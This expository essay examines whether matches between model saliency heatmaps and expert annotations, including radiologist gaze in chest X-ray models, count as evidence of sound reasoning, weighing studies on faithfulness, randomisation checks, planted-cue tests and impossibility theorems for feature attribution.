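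Supporters also point out that mismatches have exposed faults. Fel concedes that heatmaps do little in complex settings but says they are enough to identify biases in simpler ones. The clinicians who reviewed the PulmoX-Net heatmaps noticed possible artefacts in 9 of 100. Since a mismatch can reveal a fault, supporters argue, a match should count in a model's favour because somebody looked for a fault and didn't find one. A radiologist can compare a heatmap with the X-ray at a glance, while a trial at another hospital needs new patients and new labels. Lee and colleagues designed GazeX so that clinicians could check each finding against a marked region before finalising a report, but have not yet measured the effect on reporting time or missed findings.

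Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every model either reasons soundly or relies on a shortcut. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

If, to use invented numbers, 90% of sound models and 30% of models that rely on shortcuts match the experts, a match triples the odds that a model is sound. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely would become 75% confident that the model is sound. When the task is detecting an enlarged heart, a model that relies on pacemaker wires produces much the same heatmap as a sound model, so the two match rates are nearly equal and a match is almost no evidence of soundness.

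A match is weaker evidence when models are trained for it, because an alignment loss can produce a match even in a model that still uses a shortcut. If 95% of sound models and 85% of shortcut models now match, the same observer's confidence that a matching model is sound rises from 50% to only 53%. Supporters can reply that the training also makes more of the models sound. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from the models' performance on unfamiliar data, since the heatmaps now barely differ between the two groups.

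### Matches that arise without training

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The human maps of important image regions came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of a picture that matter most for recognising it and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts. For each network, the researchers computed input gradients and measured their rank correlation with the human maps. They then divided by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two randomly chosen halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

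DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, and a match of 22%, the same match as BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%. Only half of the networks beat a control that used the average human map for every picture, which reflects people's tendency to click near the middle but nothing about the individual picture. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with a smaller set of maps from games between two people, and in an experiment that gave 199 participants about half a second to classify partly hidden pictures as animal or non-animal.

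Fel and colleagues read the decline as a warning that networks were improving on the benchmark by means that people don't use. In their examples, people chose object parts, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. This reading fits the matching view, because a shortcut would raise accuracy on ImageNet's test pictures while lowering the match. But the newer networks may also have found good evidence that the players never clicked, and input gradients may describe some architectures less well than others. Testing the networks on pictures with changed backgrounds would help to separate shortcuts from good evidence, which measuring accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures cannot do.

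Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, ran a similar comparison with eye tracking. They trained three kinds of classifier on images of birds, faces and chest X-rays using labels alone, then used the gaze recordings as a benchmark. The classifiers were a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence while updating a compact internal state. The researchers scored the match between a heatmap and a gaze map as 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical maps score 1.

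On the chest X-rays, training one version of the transformer adjusted little more than its final layer, leaving almost all the weights it had learned from everyday photographs unchanged. This version scored 0.65 for its match with the radiologist's gaze and classified 73.8% of the test images correctly. A version that could adapt all its weights to X-rays scored only 0.48 for its match with gaze but classified 81.3% correctly. Vision Mamba had the highest match, about 0.82, and the lowest accuracy, 63.6%. Its heatmaps also had almost no linear correlation with gaze, and sometimes a negative one. Stefani and colleagues explain that a map can cover the same region as the gaze while distributing its intensity differently within it. They don't treat resemblance to human gaze as making a model better, and their results provide little support for that view.

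These averages count against a simple version of the view, in which a better match signals a better model. They say less about single cases, which is where a clinician would use a heatmap. *Shared Interest* (2021) describes a method for sorting individual cases by how the model's salient region overlaps the region that people marked. It uses intersection over union together with two one-sided measures: the share of the human marks that the salient region covers, and the share of the salient region that lies inside the marks. In the ten-pixel example from earlier, the model's top five pixels included three of the expert's four, so these shares are 3/4 and 3/5. Combining the overlap with whether the model was right gives eight patterns:

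| Overlap of salient region and human marks | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same region | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Salient region lies within the marks | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Salient region includes the marks and more | Sufficient context | Context confusion |
| Little overlap | Context dependent | Distractor |

Context-dependent cases are the place to look for shortcuts, because the model answered correctly while its heatmap lay outside the area people marked. Some will be harmless, as when the heatmap highlights the lines on a sports court. Confuser cases are a problem for the view because the heatmap covers what people marked and the model is still wrong. A review that includes only correct answers, as the PulmoX-Net review did, cannot find these cases. Sorting cases by whether the heatmap matches and the answer is correct helps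 reviewers decide what to inspect next, but it does not certify the model.

### Gains from training on human saliency

If models trained on human marks learn to rely on better evidence, the benefit should be greatest where the incidental cues differ from those in training. Forgery detection is a good place to look, because attackers keep inventing new forgeries. Dowling and colleagues found that a plain iris detector, trained on 20,000 images, missed fewer than 1% of attacks of kinds it had seen in training. They then trained detectors with one kind of attack left out and tested them on that kind. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine irises, the best gaze maps cut the average miss rate from 78% to 67%, the 11-point gain mentioned earlier. The average conceals large differences:

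| Kind of attack left out of training | Missed without human marks | Missed with gaze maps |
|---|---|---|
| Printed irises | 55% | 19% |
| Artificial eyes | 99% | 63% |
| Computer-generated irises | 98% | 84% |
| Textured contact lenses | 92% | 86% |
| Diseased eyes | 94% | 90% |
| Eyes of dead people | 83% | 89% |
| Printed irises with contact lenses | 23% | 39% |

Four of the five improvements were statistically significant over twelve training runs, and neither of the two increases was. Of the forgery results, these best support the view, because the comparison detector had no human marks and the test attacks were unfamiliar. However, the detector still missed two thirds of new attacks, so it is hardly dependable.

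The results are also unexpected on this view. The gaze data came from a mixture of experts and non-experts, and the more deliberate hand annotations did not help. Dowling and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this, since annotators had to highlight five regions and may have added unimportant ones to reach that number. If so, matching those annotations well would have meant matching some regions that nobody had relied on.

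For computer-generated faces, Piland and colleagues trained on the 1,821 CYBORG images and tested on 700,000, including fakes from generators that had no part in the training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real face; guessing gives 0.5. The detector trained with the original CYBORG loss scored 0.602, and those trained with two of their replacements scored 0.651, a gain larger than the spread between runs. But all three detectors trained on human marks, so the results compare ways of using the marks and don't show what the marks themselves contribute. On irises, their best method improved on the original loss by only 0.004. None of the replacements helped on chest X-rays, where the test images came from the same source as the training images. The clearest gain came on unfamiliar data,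 which fits the view, but one task is weak evidence.

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match people, using an alignment loss called the neural harmonizer that compares a network's gradients with ClickMe maps at several levels of detail. Four networks of different designs became both more human-like and more accurate on ImageNet than versions trained only to classify. The trade-off the researchers had found between the two in existing networks is therefore not inevitable. However, higher accuracy on ImageNet's own test pictures doesn't show whether the harmonised networks perform better when incidental cues change.

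### Gaze-trained radiology models

The radiology systems of 2026 also improved with gaze data. Liu and colleagues had CoGaze write X-ray reports and scored the findings with F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the report includes. Adding the gaze loss to a version that learned only to pair images with reports raised F1 from 0.507 to 0.522. In the full system, F1 rose from 0.489 with 18 gaze recordings to 0.525 with all 1,711. For comparison, removing the patient's history and symptoms from the full system lowered F1 to 0.499.

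How CoGaze used the gaze data mattered about as much as whether it used the data at all. When Liu and colleagues replaced their gaze loss with one based on intersection over union, F1 for reports fell from 0.525 to 0.503. On a separate pneumonia collection, which the model classified without further training, its score fell from 77.0% to 59.2%. Both versions learned from the same radiologists' gaze data, so the experts' knowledge alone can't explain why the better version did well, and the choice of loss must also have helped.

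GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the highest share among the models that Lee and colleagues compared. Removing any one of its three gaze-based training tasks lowered precision, recall and F1, and the largest drops came from removing the tasks that teach the order of inspection. GazeX also had the highest reported F1 on an outside collection of X-rays that it had not trained on, which is closer to the kind of test needed to support the view. The evaluation data included no rare diseases, so how well GazeX handles them is unknown.

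*Following the Diagnostic Trace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VCC-Net, which predicts where a radiologist would look and then uses the prediction to relate parts of the X-ray to one another. Accuracy in detecting a collapsed lung rose from 83.2% with the classifier alone to 88.4% with VCC-Net. For tuberculosis, where mouse movements replaced gaze, it rose from 88.4% to 92.4%. On a third collection, of 1,083 X-rays, VCC-Net scored 85.0% and the best network without gaze scored 75.7%, a difference of ten images on the usual test set of 107. VCC-Net also has an extra network that the plain classifier lacks, so some of the gain may not come from the radiologists' data. Comparisons with random marks, discussed later, address that possibility. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a shortcut present throughout a collection would also have helped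 in the test.

### Experts differ among themselves

One objection is that experts differ, so there is no single expert to match. The five GazeX radiologists all read the same 41 chest X-rays, but their gaze paths correlated at only 0.55 and 0.58 on the two axes. Squaring these correlations shows that two paths shared about a third of their variation. A model could therefore follow one radiologist closely and disagree with another.

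This puts a ceiling on the match that a sound model should reach. Suppose each radiologist's record is the sum of a part that all of them share and a personal part that is independent of everyone else's, and that the proportions are the same for each. If two radiologists correlate at $r$, a model that reproduced the shared part perfectly would correlate with the average of $k$ radiologists at

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

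With $r = 0.55$, the ceiling is 0.74 for a single radiologist and 0.93 for the average of five. A model that scored above 0.74 against one radiologist would have picked up some of that person's habits, and matching those isn't evidence of sound reasoning. Real radiologists also share habits with no diagnostic value, and the formula includes those in the target. Fel and colleagues address the same problem by dividing by 0.66, which measures networks against human agreement instead of a perfect score.

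Supporters can answer that the radiologists disagree more about the order in which to look at places than about which places to look at. A gaze path records where the eyes were at each moment, so the paths of two people who inspect the same places in a different order will correlate poorly. Lee and colleagues also reduced each recording to smooth blobs around the main places of interest and ignored the order. The average similarity between radiologists was then over 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, and the closest pair reached 0.94. GazeX scored 0.89 with each member of that pair. Heatmaps have no order either, so this comparison is fairer for most models. But some of the agreement comes from anatomy, because all five radiologists spent most of their time on the middle of the image, where the heart and lungs are. Maps from two different patients would probably look alike too.

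Agreement also varies with the finding. For a collapsed lung, the radiologists concentrated on the top and edges of the lungs, where the escaped air usually shows. For lung opacity, a general term for abnormally pale areas, they searched both lungs and their patterns varied more. A mismatch is therefore more informative for a collapsed lung than for an opacity. Agreement also depends on whose gaze was recorded. The chest X-ray recordings that Stefani and colleagues used came from one radiologist, so some of the difference between 0.65 and 0.48 may reflect that person's viewing style.

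Imitating an individual expert more closely may not be desirable. When Wu and colleagues gave their classifier the radiologists' recorded gaze instead of the predicted gaze, its accuracy in detecting a collapsed lung fell from 88.4% to 86.0%. They attribute the drop to radiologists sometimes dwelling on healthy structures that looked suspicious. A prediction learned from many readings may average out these fixations. This supports pooling data from several experts before measuring how closely a model matches them.

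Lee and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a model passes if it differs from radiologists no more than they differ from each other. This is fair to the model, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still pass. Suppose a radiologist's map is spread evenly over ten patches of the lungs, and a model's map gives each of those patches 9% of its attribution and puts the remaining 10% on a hospital's marker in the corner. The two maps have a similarity of 0.94 on Lee and colleagues' measure, as high as the similarity between the two radiologists who agreed most.

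## The view that a match shows only plausibility

Sceptics accept that a model's heatmap can fall exactly where a radiologist would look. They object that an overlap score compares the expert's marks only with the heatmap, which is produced by an attribution method. If that method misrepresents what the model relied on, the score can be high for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. Some sceptics add that even an accurate heatmap would prove less than supporters think, because a sound model may use evidence that no expert marked, and a heatmap over the right region doesn't show what the model did with that region.

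### What an overlap score measures

Plausibility and faithfulness are different properties, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned NLP researchers against measuring plausibility and claiming faithfulness. Their simplest example is a system with two components. The first predicts a label, and the second, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a sentence to justify the label. The second component learns what people tend to say about such inputs, so its sentences can be persuasive without containing any information about how the first reached the label.

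Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons why human marks cannot measure faithfulness. First, people can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Second, an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, a faithful heatmap should highlight the shadow, but a score based on the radiologist's outline would be low even though the heatmap is accurate. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human labels. Attribution mass, the pointing game, intersection over union and rank correlation with gaze all use human marks, so on this argument they measure only plausibility.

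An explanation can even help its users without being faithful. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a heatmap over a text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps more and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no connection to the ones the model used. In the paper's more worrying example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reason. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because it has legal consequences.

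Supporters of matching can accept that plausibility and faithfulness are different properties and still treat a match as evidence of faithfulness, just as a person's height is some evidence of their weight. The distinction shows that an explanation can have one property without the other. To show that a match is only weak evidence of faithfulness, sceptics also need evidence that this happens often.

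### A perfect match that misses the shortcut

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the gap can arise. Let $x_e$ be the strength of the evidence in the region that an expert outlined, and $x_s$ the brightness of a hospital's marker, which is a shortcut. The model's output is

$$f = 0.1\,x_e + 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_s)$$

and for one image $x_e = 1$ and $x_s = 2$.

1. Since $1 - x_s$ is negative, the last term is zero and the output is $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$.
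2. A small change to $x_e$ changes the output at a rate of 0.1. A small change to $x_s$ leaves the last term at zero, so its gradient is 0.
3. All the saliency therefore falls on the expert's feature. The attribution mass is 1, and the pointing game records a hit.
4. Setting $x_s$ to 0 makes the last term 1 and the output 0.1. Removing the marker takes away 1.0 of the 1.1.
5. Setting $x_e$ to 0 takes away only 0.1.

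The heatmap matches the expert perfectly, even though about 91% of the output depends on the marker. The gradient misses the marker because the marker's effect has levelled off, a weakness of input gradients described earlier.

Other attribution methods would find this shortcut. Occlusion that sets each input to 0 and SHAP with zeros as the reference input both give scores of 0.1 and 1.0, because the two effects add. But occlusion would also miss the marker if the covering patch set the marker's brightness to 1 instead of 0, because the output would stay at 1.1.

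Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer can therefore often improve the match by choosing a different method, without changing the model. A careful developer could instead treat the disagreement as a warning, since two methods that highlight different parts of the input can't both be showing everything the model relied on.

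The two-input model is artificial, and trained networks might rarely behave like it. Researchers have also tested attribution methods on trained networks. Some erased what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed. Others planted a cue that the network had to learn and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted it.

### Randomisation checks

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, recomputing the heatmap at each stage and comparing it with the original. They also randomised individual layers on their own. Their networks included a classifier for everyday photographs and smaller ones for handwritten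 digits and pictures of clothing.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed essentially the same however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap. A developer who used either method to look for a fault in those networks would have seen the same picture with or without the fault.

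In a companion check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Such a network can only guess on new images, because shuffling removed the link between features and labels. The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM again differed from those for properly trained networks. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still covered most of each digit, so a casual viewer would have found them reasonable.

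Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies the result by the difference between them. After randomisation, its heatmap of a bird still showed the bird's shape, and the sizes of its scores stayed correlated with the originals. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score would have hidden this change.

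The insensitive heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which also attract human attention, so these heatmaps will often look human whatever the model is doing. This bias is a more serious problem than random error because it creates matches, whereas random error would mostly spoil them. How much this bias helps a heatmap match a radiologist probably depends on the finding, since the border of the heart is a strong edge on a chest X-ray and a faint nodule has hardly any.

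Guided backpropagation's failure on the original randomisation check may partly reflect the choice of test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of such a check depends on the images used. When a picture contains one obvious object, a working method and an edge detector may both highlight it. The paper instead used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. For instance, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these images, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the check.

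Passing the check also proves little, because it shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. The gradient in the two-input example depends entirely on the weights, so randomising them would change it, yet it misses the marker. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the check. It found little similarity between a vision transformer's heatmaps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their checks as a way to rule methods out for particular tasks, and they did not present their paper as a final judgement on existing methods.

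### Tests with a planted cue

On ordinary data nobody knows for certain what a model uses, so there is no correct heatmap to compare with. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by building datasets in which a model has to use a particular cue. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species at a time and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted them. They then altered a known region of every picture with the positive label, for example by watermarking or blurring it. A network that classifies new pictures almost perfectly must be using the alteration or its absence, so nearly all the attribution should fall in that region.

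They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 reached over 95% accuracy on test images. SHAP, the best of the five attribution methods, placed an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture. That is about 1.7 times what an even spread would place there, using the same ratio as Chapagai and colleagues. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the cue, but they also put nearly a third of the attribution on parts of the picture that couldn't have helped to predict the label. Some of that presumably fell on the bird, where an ornithologist would look.

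The methods also failed in ways that matter for finding shortcuts. A network must have relied more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP on watermarks clearly showed this increase. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although developers need the most help with cues that are hard to see. The methods were often better at highlighting a watermark than at showing that the network had relied on its absence. A heatmap for a negative diagnosis could therefore mislead more than one for a positive diagnosis, because a missing watermark leaves nothing in the picture to highlight.

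The gap was even wider with text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to tell the two groups apart with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the network's attention weights. A person explaining why a review is positive would never highlight "the", so a human-like explanation would have missed every word the network relied on.

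A ground-truth test can misidentify the features a network uses. An earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and counted a heatmap as correct if it highlighted the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it could also classify the animals accurately with no background, so a heatmap highlighting the animal might have been right. Random labels remove this ambiguity but make the test less realistic. A blurred patch in a randomly labeled picture is very different from disease on an X-ray, and a method might do better or worse on medical images.

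### What the impossibility results rule out

Some failures don't depend on the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for the reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite in their favour.

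Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and has some rule for deciding this from the scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models where the output rises, and sensitivity the lowest among those where it falls. Then for any rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already adds up to 1. The scores therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

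An example with a single feature shows why. Let $x$ be the brightness of a hospital's marker, equal to 1 in the image and 0 in the reference input. Completeness then forces the marker's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between or beyond. Three different models get the same score:

| Model's output | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Marker's score | Effect of a slightly brighter marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
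| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $4x$ up to ½, then $3 - 2x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

A fourth model, with output $2x$ up to ½ and $2 - 2x$ after that, gives the marker a score of 0 even though a slight change in brightness would change the output. The general proof works the same way. Whatever pattern the output follows near the image, a suitable choice of output elsewhere can bring the score to any value. This requires a model flexible enough to take such shapes, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

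The theorem doesn't rule out attribution. The score of 1 in the table is correct as a measure of how much the output would fall if the marker disappeared. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient, which is not a complete method, reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. SHAP would miss that local effect here, although it found a shortcut that the gradient missed in the earlier two-input example. People misread a score when they take it to measure something the method doesn't, and a heatmap seldom comes with a statement of what it measures.

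Methods that can't be guaranteed to work for every possible model might still work on networks trained on real data. The researchers tested this on eight datasets, with ten trained networks per dataset and twenty examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, both on whether a feature should go up or down and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of numbers, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image test used single pixels, whereas an expert's outline encloses thousands. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment shows little about whether a heatmap can pick out a whole region.

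### Sound evidence that no expert marked

A model can also differ from experts without reasoning badly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model and a person can reach the same answer by different means, and that a cancer model that departs from scientific knowledge may still perform well by using other signals. They hope that accurate models might draw attention to features whose importance nobody had recognised. The sports-court lines described earlier are a small example of useful evidence that people overlooked.

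If sound models often differ from experts, neither a match nor a mismatch is very informative. The earlier example assumed that 90% of sound models and 30% of models with shortcuts match the experts. By Bayes' rule, a mismatch would then lower an observer's confidence that a model is sound from 50% to 12.5%. But suppose that only 40% of sound models match, because the rest use good evidence outside the experts' marks. A mismatch would then lower confidence from 50% to only 46%, and a match would raise it to only 57%.

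How often they differ seems to depend on the task. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how faithful maps of human gaze are when treated as explanations of a network. They deleted the highest-scoring parts of an image in steps of 1%, filling the gaps with random colours, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. In a second test, they started from a black image and restored the highest-scoring parts first. A faithful map should make confidence fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

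For two widely used image classifiers, the gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM. The classifiers still identified about 90% of the 144 test photographs correctly, so they succeeded with features that people had not focused on. Gaze recorded while people explained a label was more faithful than gaze recorded while they named the object. People may look at just enough to recognise something, but at more of the relevant parts when they have to justify the answer. The kind of human data a developer collects can therefore affect whether a sound model appears to match it.

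Object detectors, which find and box each object in a scene, gave nearly the opposite result. People searched driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses while a camera tracked their eyes. In most comparisons, their gaze maps were more faithful to two detectors than the available attribution methods were, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The exception was the deletion test on one detector, where Liu and colleagues suspected that fragmented heatmaps had distorted the score. They concluded in 2023 that people and detectors may use similar features. Part of the explanation may be simpler, because a detector can hardly find a car without the car's pixels, and Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, so the gaze maps were compared with weak baselines.

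A model's saliency map can differ from human annotations because the model used good evidence that nobody marked or because it used a shortcut, and the mismatch looks the same either way. Sceptics who make the argument from unfamiliar evidence sometimes overlook the second possibility, which gives even them a reason to investigate a mismatch.

### Where a model looked and what it did there

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show only where the important parts of the input are. Suppose one model raises its score for cardiomegaly as the heart gets wider, and another lowers it by the same amount. The usual gradient heatmap shows absolute values, so the two models' heatmaps would be identical, and both would match where the radiologist looks. The second model's mistake would be obvious from its overall accuracy, but it might not be if the model made it only in a small group of patients.

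Showing the signs would distinguish these two models, but it wouldn't show how a model combines its evidence. For example, if two features both equal 1, a model that multiplies them, $x_1x_2$, and a model that averages them, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, both output 1. In each model the two features have equal gradients, so the heatmaps are the same after software scales them. If the first feature disappears, the multiplying model's output drops to 0, but the averaging model's drops only to ½. This difference would matter for a diagnosis that requires two findings to occur together.

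Occlusion can miss both of two signs when either one is enough. If the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both features equal 1, covering one leaves the output at 1, so each feature gets a score of zero. Zhou and colleagues note that faithfulness tests that remove features one at a time have a similar flaw, since the first feature removed appears useless. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmap explanations assume the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The either-or model violates this assumption. Some tasks may come close to meeting it, but it is doubtful in chest radiography, where readers compare one lung with the other.

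Better attribution methods can't fully answer this objection, because it applies even to a correct heatmap. But many supporters make a weaker claim than the one it challenges. They can say that a match shows the model using the right evidence, and rely on accuracy tests to show that it uses that evidence in the right way. This reply works for errors common enough to affect the accuracy figures, but not for cases where the model uses different evidence in the same place, such as pacemaker wires in front of the heart.

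### Whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful

If plausible heatmaps were usually faithful too, a match would still be useful indirect evidence. In 2023, Liu and colleagues checked this image by image, using two variants of Grad-CAM that they had developed for object detectors. Heatmaps that resembled human gaze more closely did slightly better on the insertion test, with correlations of 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other. On the deletion test, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.03, and neither differed significantly from zero. Even the largest correlation means that resemblance to human gaze accounted for only about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. Detectors were a favourable place to look for a connection, because gaze maps had done well for them.

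The same researchers then adjusted the attribution method to imitate people. Their version of Grad-CAM has eight adjustable numbers, which control how it weights and smooths the gradients and feature maps. They chose the values that brought the heatmaps closest to human gaze. For the detectors, the correlation with gaze rose above 0.7 on new images. The networks had not changed, so this increase can't be evidence about the detectors' reasoning. Any match score therefore needs an account of how developers chose and tuned the attribution method.

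The effect on faithfulness again depended on the task. The more human-like heatmaps were slightly less faithful for classifiers in most comparisons, but more faithful for detectors, except on the same doubtful deletion score. Human gaze can therefore improve an attribution method in some settings, which counts against the idea that plausibility and faithfulness always conflict. But because the gain depends on the setting, a developer can't assume it without testing.

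Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, looked for a connection in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained two sizes of each to recognise biased sentences in the news, using sentences in which trained annotators had highlighted the words that made them biased. They trained each size with and without an extra loss that pushed its attention towards those words, which made eight models. They measured agreement with the annotators as an AUROC for picking out the highlighted words, where guessing gives 0.5. Across three attention-based methods, the averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

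They then asked whether a few attention heads, the units that pass information between words, could account for a model's predictions. They hid the highlighted words and recorded every head's activity on both the original and the altered sentences. Next they ran the altered sentences through the model again but restored the original activity in the heads with the largest individual effects. Let $\Delta P$ be the difference between the average predicted probability of bias for biased and for unbiased sentences. Their measure, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, was

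$$\text{retention} = \frac{\Delta P(\text{selected heads restored})}{|\Delta P(\text{full model})|}$$

A retention of 1 means the selected heads, which the researchers call a circuit, reproduce all of the model's ability to separate the two groups.

Models that agreed more with the annotators did not consistently have better retention. RoBERTa models had some of the best agreement but often weak retention, and several BERT models showed the reverse. The extra loss improved agreement for both RoBERTa models but worsened it for both BERT models when the researchers scored words by the attention that the loss acted on.

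The result fits the sceptical view but supports it only weakly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that eight models are too few for firm conclusions about how the measures relate. The human judgements used for comparison were also rather imprecise, since the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were biased and highlighted, on average, fewer than two words per biased sentence. The retention test used predictions from a simple classifier fitted to the network's final layer, rather than the network's own output.

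A deeper problem is that retention measures whether a small set of heads is enough, not whether a heatmap highlights the words the model relied on. A model could spread its work over hundreds of heads and still depend on exactly the words the annotators chose. The comparison also favours small models, because the largest circuits had 30 heads, about a fifth of those in the small version of BERT but only 8% of those in the large one. This may partly explain weak retention in a large model.

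### How much an imperfect heatmap can tell

No explanation simpler than the model can preserve everything about it, so a long enough search will always find inputs where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point against their fellow critics. They consider it unproductive to keep collecting counterexamples and propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. On this view, the failures described above don't make heatmaps worthless. In the planted-cue tests, SHAP clearly favoured the right region, and plain gradients and Grad-CAM at least respond to what a network has learned.

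A small calculation shows when an imperfect method still helps. Suppose that every sound model relies on the region experts mark, and that no model with a shortcut does. The attribution method shows the correct region except in a share $q$ of cases, when it highlights the experts' region whatever the model used. All sound models then produce a match, and so does a share $q$ of the models with shortcuts. For an observer who began at 50%, a match raises the probability that the model is sound to

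$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

With $q = 0.3$ this is 77%, so a method that often fails can still provide useful evidence. With $q = 0.9$ it is 53%. If a method always produces a human-looking heatmap, $q = 1$ and the observer stays at 50%. Guided backpropagation came close to this in the original randomisation checks.

The disagreement between sceptics and supporters is therefore partly about the size of $q$, which won't have one value. It should be close to 1 for an enlarged heart, which is in a predictable place, and lower for a small nodule. Training a model with an alignment loss could raise it. Counting more matches doesn't help to estimate $q$, because the errors that make it up are themselves matches. To estimate $q$, an experimenter needs cases where they know by other means, such as a planted cue or a change to the input, that the model relied on something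 the experts didn't mark.

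## The view that a match counts when the explanation is faithful

A middle position accepts that a match alone shows only plausibility, but treats it as evidence once separate tests have shown that the heatmap is faithful. A faithful heatmap highlights what the model relied on, so if it also covers what an expert would mark, the model relied on the expert's evidence. Ying and colleagues observe that earlier research on training models to match people generally assumed that the explanations were faithful. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) applies the same reasoning to medicine. The doctors in the study tended to assume that heatmaps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how sensible the heatmap looked. Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to test faithfulness before plausibility.

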